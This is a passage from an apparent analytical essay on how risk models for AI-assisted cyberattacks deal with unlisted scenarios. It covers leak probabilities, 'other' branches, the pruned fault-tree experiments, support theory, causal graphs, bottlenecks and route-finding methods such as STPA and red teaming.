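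Kaplan and Garrick wrote their 1981 article partly in reply to critics of the Reactor Safety Study. In their paraphrase, the critics argued that the true list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so even a careful analysis can't be trusted. Kaplan and Garrick accept that the list is infinite but reject the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because any alternative has risks too, and an analysis of those risks will be incomplete for the same reason.

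Their remedy is to add one more triplet. If the analyst has listed *N* scenarios, scenario *N* + 1 is "other", which by definition contains everything not already included:

(*s*₁, *p*₁, *x*₁), …, (*s*ₙ, *p*ₙ, *x*ₙ), (*s*ₙ₊₁, *p*ₙ₊₁, *x*ₙ₊₁)

Adding an "other" category makes the list of scenarios logically complete. Kaplan and Garrick admit that this looks like a trick, but they think it turns an emotional objection into a question about a probability. Analysts can then ask what evidence bears on that probability. They always have some, because no "other" scenario has happened yet; if one had, it would have its own place on the list. Kaplan and Garrick propose weighing that evidence with Bayes' theorem. It is much less clear whether this can justify a number for a new AI model, which has almost no history.

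The extra triplet also needs a consequence, *x*ₙ₊₁, which may be harder to estimate than the probability because an analyst who cannot say what would happen has little basis for saying how much harm it would do. People also tend to give a category like "other" too little weight.

Fault trees have a related device, the undeveloped event, which analysts draw as a diamond. This is an event that nobody has broken down further, either because it matters too little or because there is too little information. It has a name and a probability, such as a 1% chance that the power supply fails, and the probability can include causes that nobody has listed. SaferAI's broad "initial access" step works in the same way. But an undeveloped event only covers causes that fall under its heading, so a route that bypasses the power supply still needs a place under "other".

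### The leak probability

Bayesian networks can allow for omissions with a leak probability, which analysts usually add to a noisy-OR table. Under noisy-OR, each cause that is present has its own chance of producing the effect, and the causes work independently. The leak, λ, is the chance that the effect occurs when none of the listed causes is present. Max Henrion, a specialist in decision analysis, proposed this addition in the 1980s. If causes 1 to *n* are present, then

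*P*(effect) = 1 − (1 − λ) × (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose, using invented figures, that cause A produces the effect 30% of the time, cause B 20% of the time, and the leak is 5%.

| Causes present | Without a leak | With a 5% leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% |
| A only | 30% | 33.5% |
| B only | 20% | 24% |
| A and B | 44% | 46.8% |

The leak matters most in the top row. Without it, a defender who blocks both listed causes would conclude from the model that the effect is impossible.

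An attack tree can include the same leak term as one of Schneier's "unknown attack" leaves. If two known attacks have probabilities of 30% and 20% and the unknown leaf has 5%, the OR rule gives 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.95) = 46.8%, as in the network. In both cases, the 5% has to come from outside the model. The main difference is that the extra leaf in a tree stands for another way to reach a goal or subgoal, while in a network the analyst can attach a leak to any variable with a suitable table, including one that isn't a step in an attack, such as whether a firm notices a break-in.

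Analysts can easily count the leak twice. An expert's estimate of how often the effect occurs when only A is present (33.5% here) already includes the leak, so entering it as *p*₁ raises the result to 36.8%. The correct value for *p*₁ is 1 − (0.665 ÷ 0.95), or 30%. Small leaks also add up. If any one of ten variables can cause the harm by itself, and each has an independent leak of 5%, the chance of harm is 40% even when no listed cause is present.

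An analyst who adds a fixed leak out of caution raises the estimate of total risk but slightly lowers the estimate of uplift, the amount AI adds to that risk. Suppose AI raises the chance that one listed cause produces the effect from 20% to 30%. Without a leak, the uplift is 10 percentage points. If the leak is 5% both with and without AI, the probability of the effect rises from 24% to 33.5%, so the uplift is 9.5 points. If AI also raises the leak from 5% to 10%, the probability with AI is 37% and the uplift is 13 points. A single leak value does not show how much a model changes the unlisted routes, which is the important question for a decision about releasing it.

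### Completeness uncertainty

Later guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies less on a single number to cover everything a risk model omits. NUREG-1855, first published in 2009, distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty concerns the values in the model, model uncertainty concerns how to represent what the model includes, and completeness uncertainty concerns what it leaves out.

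The guidance on completeness uncertainty treats known omissions differently from those that nobody has identified. For a known omission, analysts can show that it is too small to affect the decision, make a deliberately pessimistic calculation, or extend the model. The amateur attacks that SaferAI excluded are known omissions, and so is any new combination that somebody has written down. An analyst could assume a large number of amateur attackers and check whether the total changes enough to affect the decision.

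The guidance offers no such calculation for contributors that nobody has identified. Regulators instead rely on safety margins, several independent layers of protection, and monitoring plants while they run. These precautions can work even against an accident that nobody foresaw. For example, a containment building can hold in radioactive material regardless of what caused the leak.

Analysts can also search for scenarios more systematically, so that fewer routes remain unknown. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, treat finding scenarios as a part of risk assessment with its own methods. For AI, Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and others in which assessors start with a system's capabilities, its knowledge, its tools and access, and the areas of life it could affect, rather than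 with familiar attacks. They then trace routes forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. This should reveal more new combinations and new actors than a list of past attacks would, but the assessors still depend on the categories they start with.

The nuclear approach may not carry over well. Jackson and colleagues object that classical methods assume analysts can broadly identify in advance how a system will fail, which suits a reactor better than a general-purpose AI model. They also report that no objective test exists for whether a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity. No published model of AI-assisted attacks has therefore met the Lewis panel's standard of reasonable assurance that the omissions are small.

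Monitoring is easier to apply here. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 of ATT&CK, released in October, added techniques that target or use AI, along with a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Each addition gives analysts another known step to include in their trees and graphs, but only after an attacker has used it and someone has noticed.

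## Experiments on whether people notice missing branches

An analyst can add an "other" branch to any risk model, but somebody has to judge how much of the risk belongs in it. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how well people make this judgement. They removed branches from a fault tree and asked participants to estimate from what was left. The participants made little allowance for the missing branches.

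### A car that won't start

The full tree divided the reasons a car might not start into six branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh branch was called "all other problems". One group of college students saw this tree, and two other groups each saw a version with three branches missing. Everyone estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures would fall under each branch. The instructions warned them that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

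Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "other". When the first three branches were left out, readers who allowed for them would have added their share to "other". That would have raised "other" to 46.8%, but it received 14.0%.

The same psychologists repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The results below come from a later account, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), except for the "gap ignored" column, which is calculated from the full-tree answers.

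| Readers of the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" in full tree | Gap ignored | Actual answer | Full allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

"Gap ignored" is the answer someone would give if they divided the 100 failures among the remaining branches in the old proportions, as if the removed branches had never existed. For the first group of students, that is 7.8 ÷ (26.4 + 19.3 + 7.6 + 7.8), or 12.8%, and their actual answer was barely higher.

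Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That seems slightly harsh, because the mechanics gave "other" more than twice the share it would have had if they had ignored the missing branches. But they still gave it less than half the share it should have had, though only 13 mechanics saw the full tree for comparison. A later set of experiments, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but did not adjust completely.

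In a follow-up to the student experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. This result is more worrying for risk estimates because it means a missing branch can lower the estimate of total risk as well as distort how that risk is divided among the branches.

The "full allowance" figures come from the answers of students who saw the full tree, not from records of real breakdowns, and those students may have overrated the branches they saw. The experiment therefore shows that people give inconsistent estimates when the same problem is drawn in two ways, but it doesn't show how far either estimate is from the truth.

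### Why "other" stays small

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people overlook missing branches. One is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A tree prompts people to think of examples only for the branches it shows. Slovic and colleagues cite research on people living on flood plains, who seemed to treat the recent floods they had experienced as an upper limit on future losses.

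Another explanation, which Hirt and Castellan raised in 1988, is that some causes fit more than one branch. A corroded cable between the battery and the starter motor could belong to either branch, so a reader whose tree has no starting branch might reasonably count it under the battery. If this is right, part of the shortfall in "other" isn't a mistake, because readers have counted those causes under the remaining branches.

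The last explanation is credibility. Readers may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important, and conclude that the rest must be minor.

To separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and credibility, Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the story that accompanied the tree, watched people think of causes, and had people sort causes into categories. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity adds to the problem when the tree's designer can't eliminate it. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, even though the participants had clear ideas about what a credible tree should contain.

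Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Clearer labels would reduce ambiguity. A note saying that the list may be incomplete would mainly correct misplaced trust in the tree's maker, but such trust was apparently not the cause. The original instructions had also included such a note, without much success. Countering availability requires something that brings the missing causes to mind.

### Support theory

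Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two separate branches. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain both this result and the neglect of "other" by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

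*P*(A rather than B) = *s*(A) ÷ (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

If A consists of two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, naming them usually increases the support and never reduces it:

*s*(A) ≤ *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂)

If the percentages students gave in the full tree are treated as measures of support, the battery, fuel and engine branches have a combined support of 53.3. The starting system, ignition, mischief and "other", listed separately, have a combined support of 46.8. When "other" had to cover all four, it received 14.0% beside the same three branches. That implies a support of about 8.7, since 8.7 ÷ (8.7 + 53.3) = 14.0%, which is less than a fifth of what the same causes had when listed separately.

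In Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people judged an event more probable when it was described in parts, and less probable when the alternative was described in parts. The effect was stronger when they judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies. The students had estimated frequencies, "out of every 100", but most risk models use estimates worded as probabilities, which could make the neglect of missing branches worse.

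Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest a simpler mechanism, in which a typical assessor starts by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjusts too little. With seven categories, each would start at 14%, and with four, at 25%. "Other" would start with the same share as the rest, however many possibilities it covers. An analyst could therefore raise the estimate for a kind of attack by splitting its entry in two, without any new evidence.

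Support theory also complicates the case for asking experts one broad question about total damage. "All the damage this model will cause" is a single label for many kinds of harm, and the theory predicts that experts will give it a lower figure than the sum of their estimates for each kind. It does not predict which figure will be more accurate. The sum could be too high, because experts may give each item on a long list too much weight.

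### Reading trees and graphs

Lallie and colleagues used a questionnaire built around attack scenarios to test how well people from different backgrounds understood attacks shown as fault trees and as attack graphs. *From Attack Trees to Attack Graphs* (Gerritse, 2026) reports that the attack graphs generally helped people understand the attacks better. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) reports that the participants with technical training did much better than those without it.

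Gerritse ran a similar comparison with 36 people, mostly computer science students, friends, relatives and their colleagues. Twenty-five had a background in IT. A computer program converted attack–defence trees into attack graphs, so that both diagrams contained the same information. Half the participants saw the tree first and half saw the graph first. In the hardest scenario, which combined OR gates with ordinary and sequential AND gates, they had to pick all the valid routes, of which there were two, from a list of options.

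| Valid routes found | Tree first (18 people) | Graph first (18 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 10 |
| One | 12 | 7 |
| None | 3 | 1 |

If the type of diagram made no difference, a gap this wide in the number of people who found both routes would occur about 4% of the time. The gap probably arose because the graph draws each route in full, while a reader of the tree has to work the routes out from the gates. But more participants rated defences clear or very clear in the tree (29) than in the graph (17).

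Participants' preferences did not match their performance. After seeing both versions of the hardest scenario, 24 of the 36 said that the tree made it easier to follow all the possible routes, and 29 preferred trees overall. A team that chooses the diagram its reviewers find more comfortable could therefore end up with the one in which they overlook more. *Evaluating practitioner cyber-security attack graph configuration preferences* (2018) is also of limited use here, because it found that 212 lecturers, students and practitioners preferred attack graphs that run from top to bottom but did not measure how well they understood them.

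Results for one attack graph may not apply to another. *A Review of Attack Graph and Attack Tree Visual Syntax* (Lallie, Debattista and Bal, 2019) examined more than 180 published diagrams and found over seventy ways of drawing attack graphs and about twenty of drawing attack trees. Many of the graphs did not show whether an attacker needs all the conditions leading to a step (AND) or only one of them (OR), which any attack tree makes explicit.

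These comparisons measure how well readers find routes that are in the diagram. Gerritse's study did not test whether participants noticed missing routes. Attack graphs are also not causal graphs, so the results are weak evidence of whether people would read a Bayesian network more completely than a tree.

### Neglected variables in causal reasoning

Some experiments on causal reasoning come closer to that question. In *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference*, participants learned which features of an invented category cause which others, and then judged how likely particular features were. Their judgements differed from those of a causal Bayesian network because they ignored relevant variables. They also failed to allow properly for variables whose values they didn't know. Their judgements improved when the experimenters told them whether the alternative causes were present.

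These participants neglected variables they had been taught about, which suggests that including a variable in a causal model does not ensure that people will consider it. If software does the calculation, it will include every variable in the network. But the experts who supply the probabilities still have to reason about causes themselves, for instance when they estimate how often an attack succeeds if a listed capability is absent.

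The experiment did not test whether people notice that a variable is missing. A direct counterpart to the pruned fault tree would remove a common cause from a finished causal graph and compare estimates from people who saw each version. The fault-tree results measure a weakness of trees but are no evidence that causal graphs lack it. If availability is the main cause, a missing variable should be about as easy to overlook as a missing branch. The car tree had a line labelled "all other problems", but a Bayesian network has no equivalent unless its maker adds a leak probability or an "other" variable.

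### Experts and a finished risk model

The pruned-tree results apply only partly to the way SaferAI consulted experts. The students had to divide 100 failures among the branches, so any they left out of "other" went to the named causes. SaferAI's experts estimated each quantity separately, so a missing scenario didn't inflate their other estimates in this way, but it contributed nothing to the total.

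The order of the work makes omissions harder to find. Murray and colleagues developed their list of nine scenarios over several rounds with input from four cybersecurity experts. After that, the experts' tasks were narrower. One specialist checked the values in each baseline model and suggested corrections, and a single expert checked all the simulated experts' uplift estimates for implausible ones. Someone asked to check a number has no particular reason to ask whether a scenario is missing.

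Reviewers who check a number that is already filled in may also anchor on it, meaning that they adjust it too little. A reviewer who would have estimated 30% on their own may accept 60% as plausible, or correct it only to 50%. Their approval is therefore weaker evidence than an independent estimate of 60%. The nine human experts made their first estimates separately, which kept them from anchoring on one another, but they could still anchor on a shared starting point because they all worked from the same steps.

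Asking experts for ranges does not solve the problem. Slovic and colleagues report that when people are 98% sure a range contains the true value, they are wrong 20–50% of the time. In one study they describe, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the actual height, and none of the seven ranges did. Ranges this narrow do not cover the uncertainty about the listed quantities, so they are unlikely to account for unlisted routes.

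If availability is the main problem, a better precaution is to have specialists list the routes they can think of before they see the model. The organisers can then compare the lists with the diagram. The number of routes they ask for may matter. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew relatively little about the subject gave "other" a smaller share if they had come up with many reasons for a failure than if they had come up with few. Thinking of many reasons felt difficult, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other causes were rare. People who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled. Asking for a long list of missing routes may therefore help a panel of specialists but falsely reassure a panel of generalists.

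## Does a causal graph capture routes that nobody listed?

Because people tend to overlook what is missing from a diagram, it would be useful to have one that covers more than its makers listed. There are four arguments that causal graphs do so:

- A graph of variables contains combinations that nobody wrote down as a scenario.
- Data that do not fit the graph can reveal a hidden cause.
- New incidents correct the model.
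- If every route to a harm passes through one bottleneck, limiting the bottleneck also limits the routes nobody has thought of.

Each argument holds under certain conditions that AI misuse often doesn't meet, and most of the arguments also apply to attack trees.

### Combinations of listed variables

A Bayesian network with 20 two-valued variables assigns a probability to each of 1,048,576 combinations of values, without anyone listing them. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson and colleagues suggest several ways to explore these combinations. An analyst can set the final variable to "intolerable" and see which causes become more likely, enter hypothetical values for several variables at once, or vary one at a time to see which matters most. Any of these might draw attention to a combination nobody had considered, such as cheap access to a capable AI model when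 many firms have cut their security staff.

But the network treats a combination of steps as a route to harm only if its probability tables give that combination some chance of causing harm. Suppose a burglar reads half of a safe's code on a note and overhears the other half, and the attack tree has no branch that joins the two steps. A network converted from that tree has a state in which the burglar knows both halves, but its tables give the burglar no chance of opening the safe in that state.

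The argument is stronger if a general rule fills in the tables. The rule that a burglar who has learned every digit can open the safe covers any pair of sources, including pairs that the analyst never considered. But noisy-OR, another general rule, gives the wrong answer here. Neither half of the code opens the safe alone, so each has a chance of zero, and noisy-OR gives 1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) = 0 for the two together. It misses combinations whose parts achieve nothing separately. People are likely to miss these combinations too.

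Computed attack graphs also get their extra combinations from a general rule and a list of parts, although their arrows don't represent causes in Pearl's sense. The advantage therefore isn't unique to causal graphs, and neither kind of graph covers combinations that include parts missing from its list.

### Evidence of a hidden common cause

Data about the recorded variables can sometimes show that another variable is missing. Suppose the two neighbours whose lights tend to go out together each have their own switch. If either light affected the other, turning off that light's switch would make the other light more likely to be off. If the records show that each switch is related only to the light in its own house, neither light affects the other. They must have a common cause that isn't in the records, in this case the power line.

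In *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993), the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines developed this kind of reasoning into algorithms that search data for causal structure and can detect some hidden common causes. The algorithms assume that no influences exactly cancel each other out. *A Graphical Approach to Diagnosing the Validity of the Conditional Independence Assumptions* describes a less ambitious check, which compares a network's independence assumptions with data. The check is useful when experts supplied the structure, but a mismatch could mean a wrong arrow instead of a missing variable.

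Even a clear result doesn't identify the missing cause. The lights might share a power line or a timer, and someone still has to think of these possibilities and investigate them. A route that doesn't affect any of the recorded variables won't show up in the data.

The weaker the dependence between two steps, the more data an analyst needs to detect it. In the earlier example of two steps that rely on one AI capability, each step succeeded 18% of the time and both succeeded 9% of the time, a correlation of 0.39. An analyst would need complete records of about 50 attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation at the usual 5% significance level. For a correlation of 0.1, the analyst would need nearly 800. Showing that a link is absent, as the argument about the switches requires, takes still more data.

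Records of cyber attacks rarely have the form a causal graph needs. Attackers often reach the second step only after succeeding at the first, so nobody sees how the second would have gone if the first had failed. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues report that many records show only that an incident occurred, not which tools or AI capabilities were involved. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's contribution even when other sources confirm it.

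Victims' choices about which attacks to report can also create false signs of a hidden cause. If two unrelated features each make an attack more likely to be reported, they will seem related among the reported attacks, just as mileage and brand become related among cars that perform badly.

Cyber ranges could provide better data, because researchers can record every success and failure. But the ten runs that Anterola and colleagues used for Mythos Preview would be too few, and a range contains only the machines and defences its designers included. An analyst could also test whether an attack tree's leaves are independent. A failed test would expose the same omission, but an ordinary attack tree has no place to add the common cause once somebody finds it.

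### Why "something else" has no definite probability

Analysts can update a Bayesian network after each incident, but it is difficult to correct omissions this way. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives an example. A food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella, assuming that 1% of dishes are infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The inspector then thinks of another explanation, that the test strips are contaminated.

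The table gives each explanation the same initial probability as its rivals.

| Explanation | Chance of five positive tests | Probability with two explanations | Probability with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen takes precautions | 0.00000001% | 0.00003% | Almost 0% |
| Kitchen takes no precautions | 0.032% | 99.99997% | 0.03% |
| Test strips are contaminated | 100% | Not considered | 99.97% |

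Before thinking of the strips, the inspector would have been almost certain that the kitchen was at fault, and more positive tests would only have increased that confidence. A risk model with a fixed list of routes can make the same error by attributing each incident to whichever listed route fits it least badly. But the inspector could have suspected a missing explanation, because the result was very unlikely under both original ones. Similarly, a series of incidents that is very improbable under a risk model is a reason to look for a missing route.

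The obvious remedy is to include "something else" from the start. Philosophers call this a catch-all hypothesis. With a catch-all, the probability of the evidence *E* is

*P*(*E*) = sum over listed hypotheses of *P*(*H*) × *P*(*E* | *H*) + *P*(other) × *P*(*E* | other)

Bayes' theorem divides by *P*(*E*), so every updated probability depends on the last term. The analyst therefore needs to know how likely the evidence would be if the truth were something nobody has thought of. Salmon (1990), in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, considers this hopeless, because it would mean guessing the future history of science. In the 19th century, for example, physicists could not explain certain dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight with either the wave theory or the particle theory of light. With hindsight, the lines were evidence for "something else", but nobody at the time could have calculated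 how strong that evidence was.

The statistician L. J. Savage was more accommodating. In remarks reprinted in the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015), he said a "something else" hypothesis was workable for anyone who could believe in good faith that it was rather improbable. That is hard to believe of an AI model whose developer defines a danger level partly by novel attack strategies. George Barnard, whom Savage was answering, thought this catch-all hypothesis undermined the whole calculation. In an exchange reproduced in a later post, *G.A. Barnard* (2017), Dennis Lindley proposed reserving a small probability, ε, for the other hypotheses. Barnard replied that the scale of all the remaining probabilities would then depend on ε.

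Salmon avoids the problem by comparing only the listed theories. Dividing one theory's updated probability by another's cancels *P*(*E*), which removes the catch-all too. Wenmackers and Romeijn also leave the catch-all's numbers undefined. Their inspector can still conclude that a kitchen without precautions is about three million times as probable as one with them, but can't give a probability for either. Such ratios may be enough to rank the listed routes by priority, but a regulator can't use them to determine whether total harm is above a limit.

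This objection applies only partly to Kaplan and Garrick's "other" scenario, because its probability can stand for a frequency. An analyst who doesn't know what an unlisted incident would look like can still count how often one happens. If such incidents occurred at random three times a year on average, there would be only a 5% chance of a year without any. A year without one is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below three a year. But a month without one after the release of a new AI model only suggests a rate below 36 a year. The count also depends on people noticing the incidents and recognising that they do not fit the list.

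### Beliefs after a discovery

Ordinary updating cannot deal with a newly discovered route, because the model gave it no probability to update. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) offers a theory of growing awareness in which a new possibility takes its probability from the old ones, in proportion to their probabilities. This reverses ordinary updating, which rules out possibilities and divides their probability proportionally among the rest. If A had 60% and B had 40%, and the newly discovered C gets 20%, A falls to 48% and B to 32%, so A is still one and a half times as probable as B.

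*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2019) combines the two processes. A person first extends their probabilities to cover what they have just discovered, then updates them in the usual way.

One of Karni and Vierø's examples resembles a missing arrow. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about both the bowls and the fever, but not the connection. If they had filled in a grid of all possible arrows, like Nadkarni and Shenoy's, they would have had to consider whether one affected the other, but they would probably have answered no. A grid of known variables would not have helped Columbus even that much, because he could not have listed an unknown continent among the possible results of his voyage.

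These theories show how to make room for a discovery but not how to estimate its probability, so the 20% in the example has to come from another source. Wenmackers and Romeijn take the new probability from the catch-all rather than from the old hypotheses, and their rule also preserves the ratios among those hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a newly discovered disease, which doctors move from "some unknown disease" to the list of known ones. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) also allow for discoveries that rule out things people had thought possible.

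Karni and Vierø (2014) go further and model people who expect to discover things they cannot yet imagine. In their theory, a person's choices reveal how likely they think such a discovery is. This gives a residual term a clear meaning, but a belief inferred from choices may still be wrong.

The proportional rule applies only to possibilities that exclude one another, such as which of several routes an attacker used in a particular incident. In a risk estimate, several routes can cause harm in the same year, so discovering route C adds to the total and does not reduce the harm from A and B unless attackers switch to it. Analysts have to account for this whether they use a tree or a graph.

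### Tests of a finished network

The usual way to validate a network built from expert opinion is to ask the same experts whether they agree with it. *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks* (Pitchforth and Mengersen, 2013) argues that this is insufficient because experts seldom disagree with their own judgements. It adapts seven kinds of validity from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. Jackson and colleagues suggest how five of these might apply to AI cyber risk. The table's last column gives the kind of omission each could plausibly reveal.

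| Validity | Question | Omission it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Nomological | Does the structure fit established accounts of attacks? | A step that is already well known |
| Face | Do specialists think the model measures what it should? | Something those specialists happen to remember |
| Content | Does the model cover the whole subject, or are key variables missing? | A variable that someone else has described |
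| Concurrent | Do its results agree with other measures, such as red-team exercises? | A gap that the other measure does not share |
| Predictive | Given earlier data, does it correctly predict new incidents? | A route that somebody has already used |

Content validity is the test most relevant to missing routes. Pitchforth and Mengersen developed their tests while modelling how long arriving passengers take to get through Australian airports. They check content by comparing the model with the factors in published work and those that regulators consider important. This can reveal a missing factor only if someone else has already identified it. The nomological test could count against a model that includes a new kind of route, because the route may not fit established accounts. Pitchforth and Mengersen accept that a model may fail this test for good reason in a field where the basic ideas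 are changing.

They also recommend asking a separate group of experts to check the model. In one test, these experts see several versions of the model and try to pick out the original. This is a stronger check than asking the people who built it, though both groups may have learned from the same catalogue of attacks.

Jackson and colleagues propose checking whether a model could have predicted the GTG-1002 espionage campaign from earlier data. The test is worthwhile, but modellers who already know about the campaign can easily build a network that passes. A fairer test would use incidents that happen after the model is complete, but very few severe ones are available. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues contrast this with flood insurance, where modellers can check predictions against flood records. For catastrophic AI misuse, waiting for enough outcomes would defeat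 the purpose of the model.

Researchers can test parts of a risk model sooner, for example by measuring how much an AI model helps novices with a particular task and comparing the result with the experts' estimate. Jackson and colleagues also recommend recording the evidence for every assumption and reviewing the risk model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or the discovery of a new kind of campaign. All of these checks work equally well for an attack tree.

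### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck can limit the risk from routes that nobody has imagined. If a harm cannot happen without a condition *C*, then

*P*(harm) ≤ *P*(*C*)

however many routes there are. Suppose a burglar can reach a safe only by getting into the house, and has a 5% chance of doing that. The chance that the burglar opens the safe is then at most 5%, even if there is a way to open it that nobody knows about.

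In a causal graph, the bottleneck is a variable that every causal chain to the harm must include, and the tables give no chance of harm without it. An attack tree can represent the same limit with an AND gate at the root that joins "get into the house" to "open the safe". An unknown way of opening the safe would go under the second branch, so the 5% limit would still hold. Users of fault trees already look for such steps. Touzet and colleagues note that the smallest combinations of failures that cause an accident help analysts decide what to quantify and prevent first, and a step that appears in all of these combinations is a bottleneck.

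Neither diagram can prove that a step is necessary. If *C* is on every route in the diagram, that shows only that nobody has drawn a route around it. The safe might leave the house for repair, for example. If an attacker has a probability *b* of causing the harm without *C*, the limit becomes

*P*(harm) ≤ *P*(*C*) + (1 − *P*(*C*)) × *b*

If a burglar has a 5% chance of getting into the house and, if that fails, a 4% chance of opening the safe some other way, the upper limit on the chance that the safe is opened rises from 5% to 8.8%. To get the 4% figure, the analyst is again trying to estimate an unlisted route.

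Murray and colleagues argue that if one AI capability opens up a whole set of routes, developers can concentrate their safeguards on it. They also describe a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues that starts with such a condition:

*P*(harmful scenario) = *P*(capability exists) × *P*(misuse, if it exists) × *P*(harm, if misused)

The first factor limits the risk from every scenario that uses that capability, but an unlisted route might use a different capability. Access to the AI model is a safer bottleneck, because a model cannot directly help attackers if neither they nor anyone working with them can use it. But if the model is open to the public, the probability of access is close to 1 and the limit is useless.

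The word "bottleneck" also has a weaker meaning. According to Murray and colleagues, Rodriguez and colleagues use it for any step that takes at least 10% of the resources an attack requires. Finding these steps helps show where AI would save attackers the most effort. It doesn't put an upper limit on the total risk, because attackers may be able to replace such a step with one that takes fewer resources, and one attack could have as many as ten of these bottlenecks.

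### The advantages of a tree

An attack tree starts with one goal and works backwards, so a reviewer can ask at every gate how else this could happen. A causal graph of 20 variables has 190 pairs, most of them probably without an arrow between them. For each missing arrow, the graph doesn't show whether its makers rejected it or never thought of it.

Jackson and colleagues count transparency among the advantages of Bayesian networks, because readers can trace an estimate back to its causes. This helps reviewers check the causes that are in the network, but finding missing routes is simpler with a tree.

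That may not achieve much, since even mechanics allowed too little for the missing branches in the experiments with the car that wouldn't start. A tree makes a gap easier to describe and repair once somebody has noticed it, but there is no good evidence that a tree helps people notice gaps.

Starting an attack tree from a clear goal also narrows the search for routes. A tree about stealing money will not include routes to a power cut, and a harm that nobody names will not have a tree. A causal graph can include several harms and show how one cause contributes to all of them, but its makers still have to think of each harm.

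### Searching for routes

If a route is missing from both diagrams, someone has to find it before adding it, so the search method matters more than the notation. The published methods differ in where analysts search.

Wisakanto and colleagues' method searches forwards from a list of the AI system's features and backwards from the harm. According to Jackson and colleagues' description of the method, assessors ask whether each feature could be a bottleneck, how it interacts with the others, and what could go wrong if the system is good or bad at something. A forward search could find a harm that nobody would have chosen as the root of a tree, and a backward search could find a cause that nobody had associated with the system.

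Murray and colleagues call the method systematic but warn that it may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. A list of only 30 items has 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three. Assessors must therefore choose which scenarios to pursue, and could discard an important route at that stage. They would at least have a record of what they discarded, which later reviewers could revisit.

Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for failures of control. They draw the people and machines that control a process, the actions they can take and the information they receive. They then ask what would happen if a controller failed to act, acted when it shouldn't, acted at the wrong time or stopped too soon. These questions could have led analysts to the operators' mistake at Three Mile Island even if their tree had no branch for it.

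Touzet and colleagues apply STPA to the release of an AI model. In their example, an automated filter approves a request it should have refused, and the human override comes too late. The method is well suited to finding such gaps in a developer's safeguards, but less obviously suited to the rest of a misuse route, because the developer doesn't control the attackers or their victims.

Red teaming, in which specialists try to defeat a system's defences, can reveal routes that no one would have found by filling in a diagram, because the specialists can adapt their approach to the results they get. But their failure to find a route is weak evidence that none exists. Jackson and colleagues warn that tests often underestimate what an AI model can do for determined attackers who combine it with other tools, and that evaluations typically establish only a lower bound on its abilities.

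Incident reports can reveal a route that no specialist imagined, but usually only after somebody has used it. Reports of near misses can give earlier warning. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson and colleagues cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs as a trusted third party because companies were reluctant to share information directly with regulators. A similar system for AI could pass on warnings like the one from Davis-Besse that never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Participants in their workshop also suggested legal protection for people who report a route before there is a defence against it.

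There is no accepted way to measure which of these methods finds the most routes, and Jackson and colleagues list ways of assessing coverage among the priorities for research. Many workshop participants wanted to share detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies, to avoid helping attackers. A published tree or graph may therefore leave out routes that specialists know well, and readers cannot tell deliberate gaps from accidental ones.

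## Where both structures fail for AI capabilities

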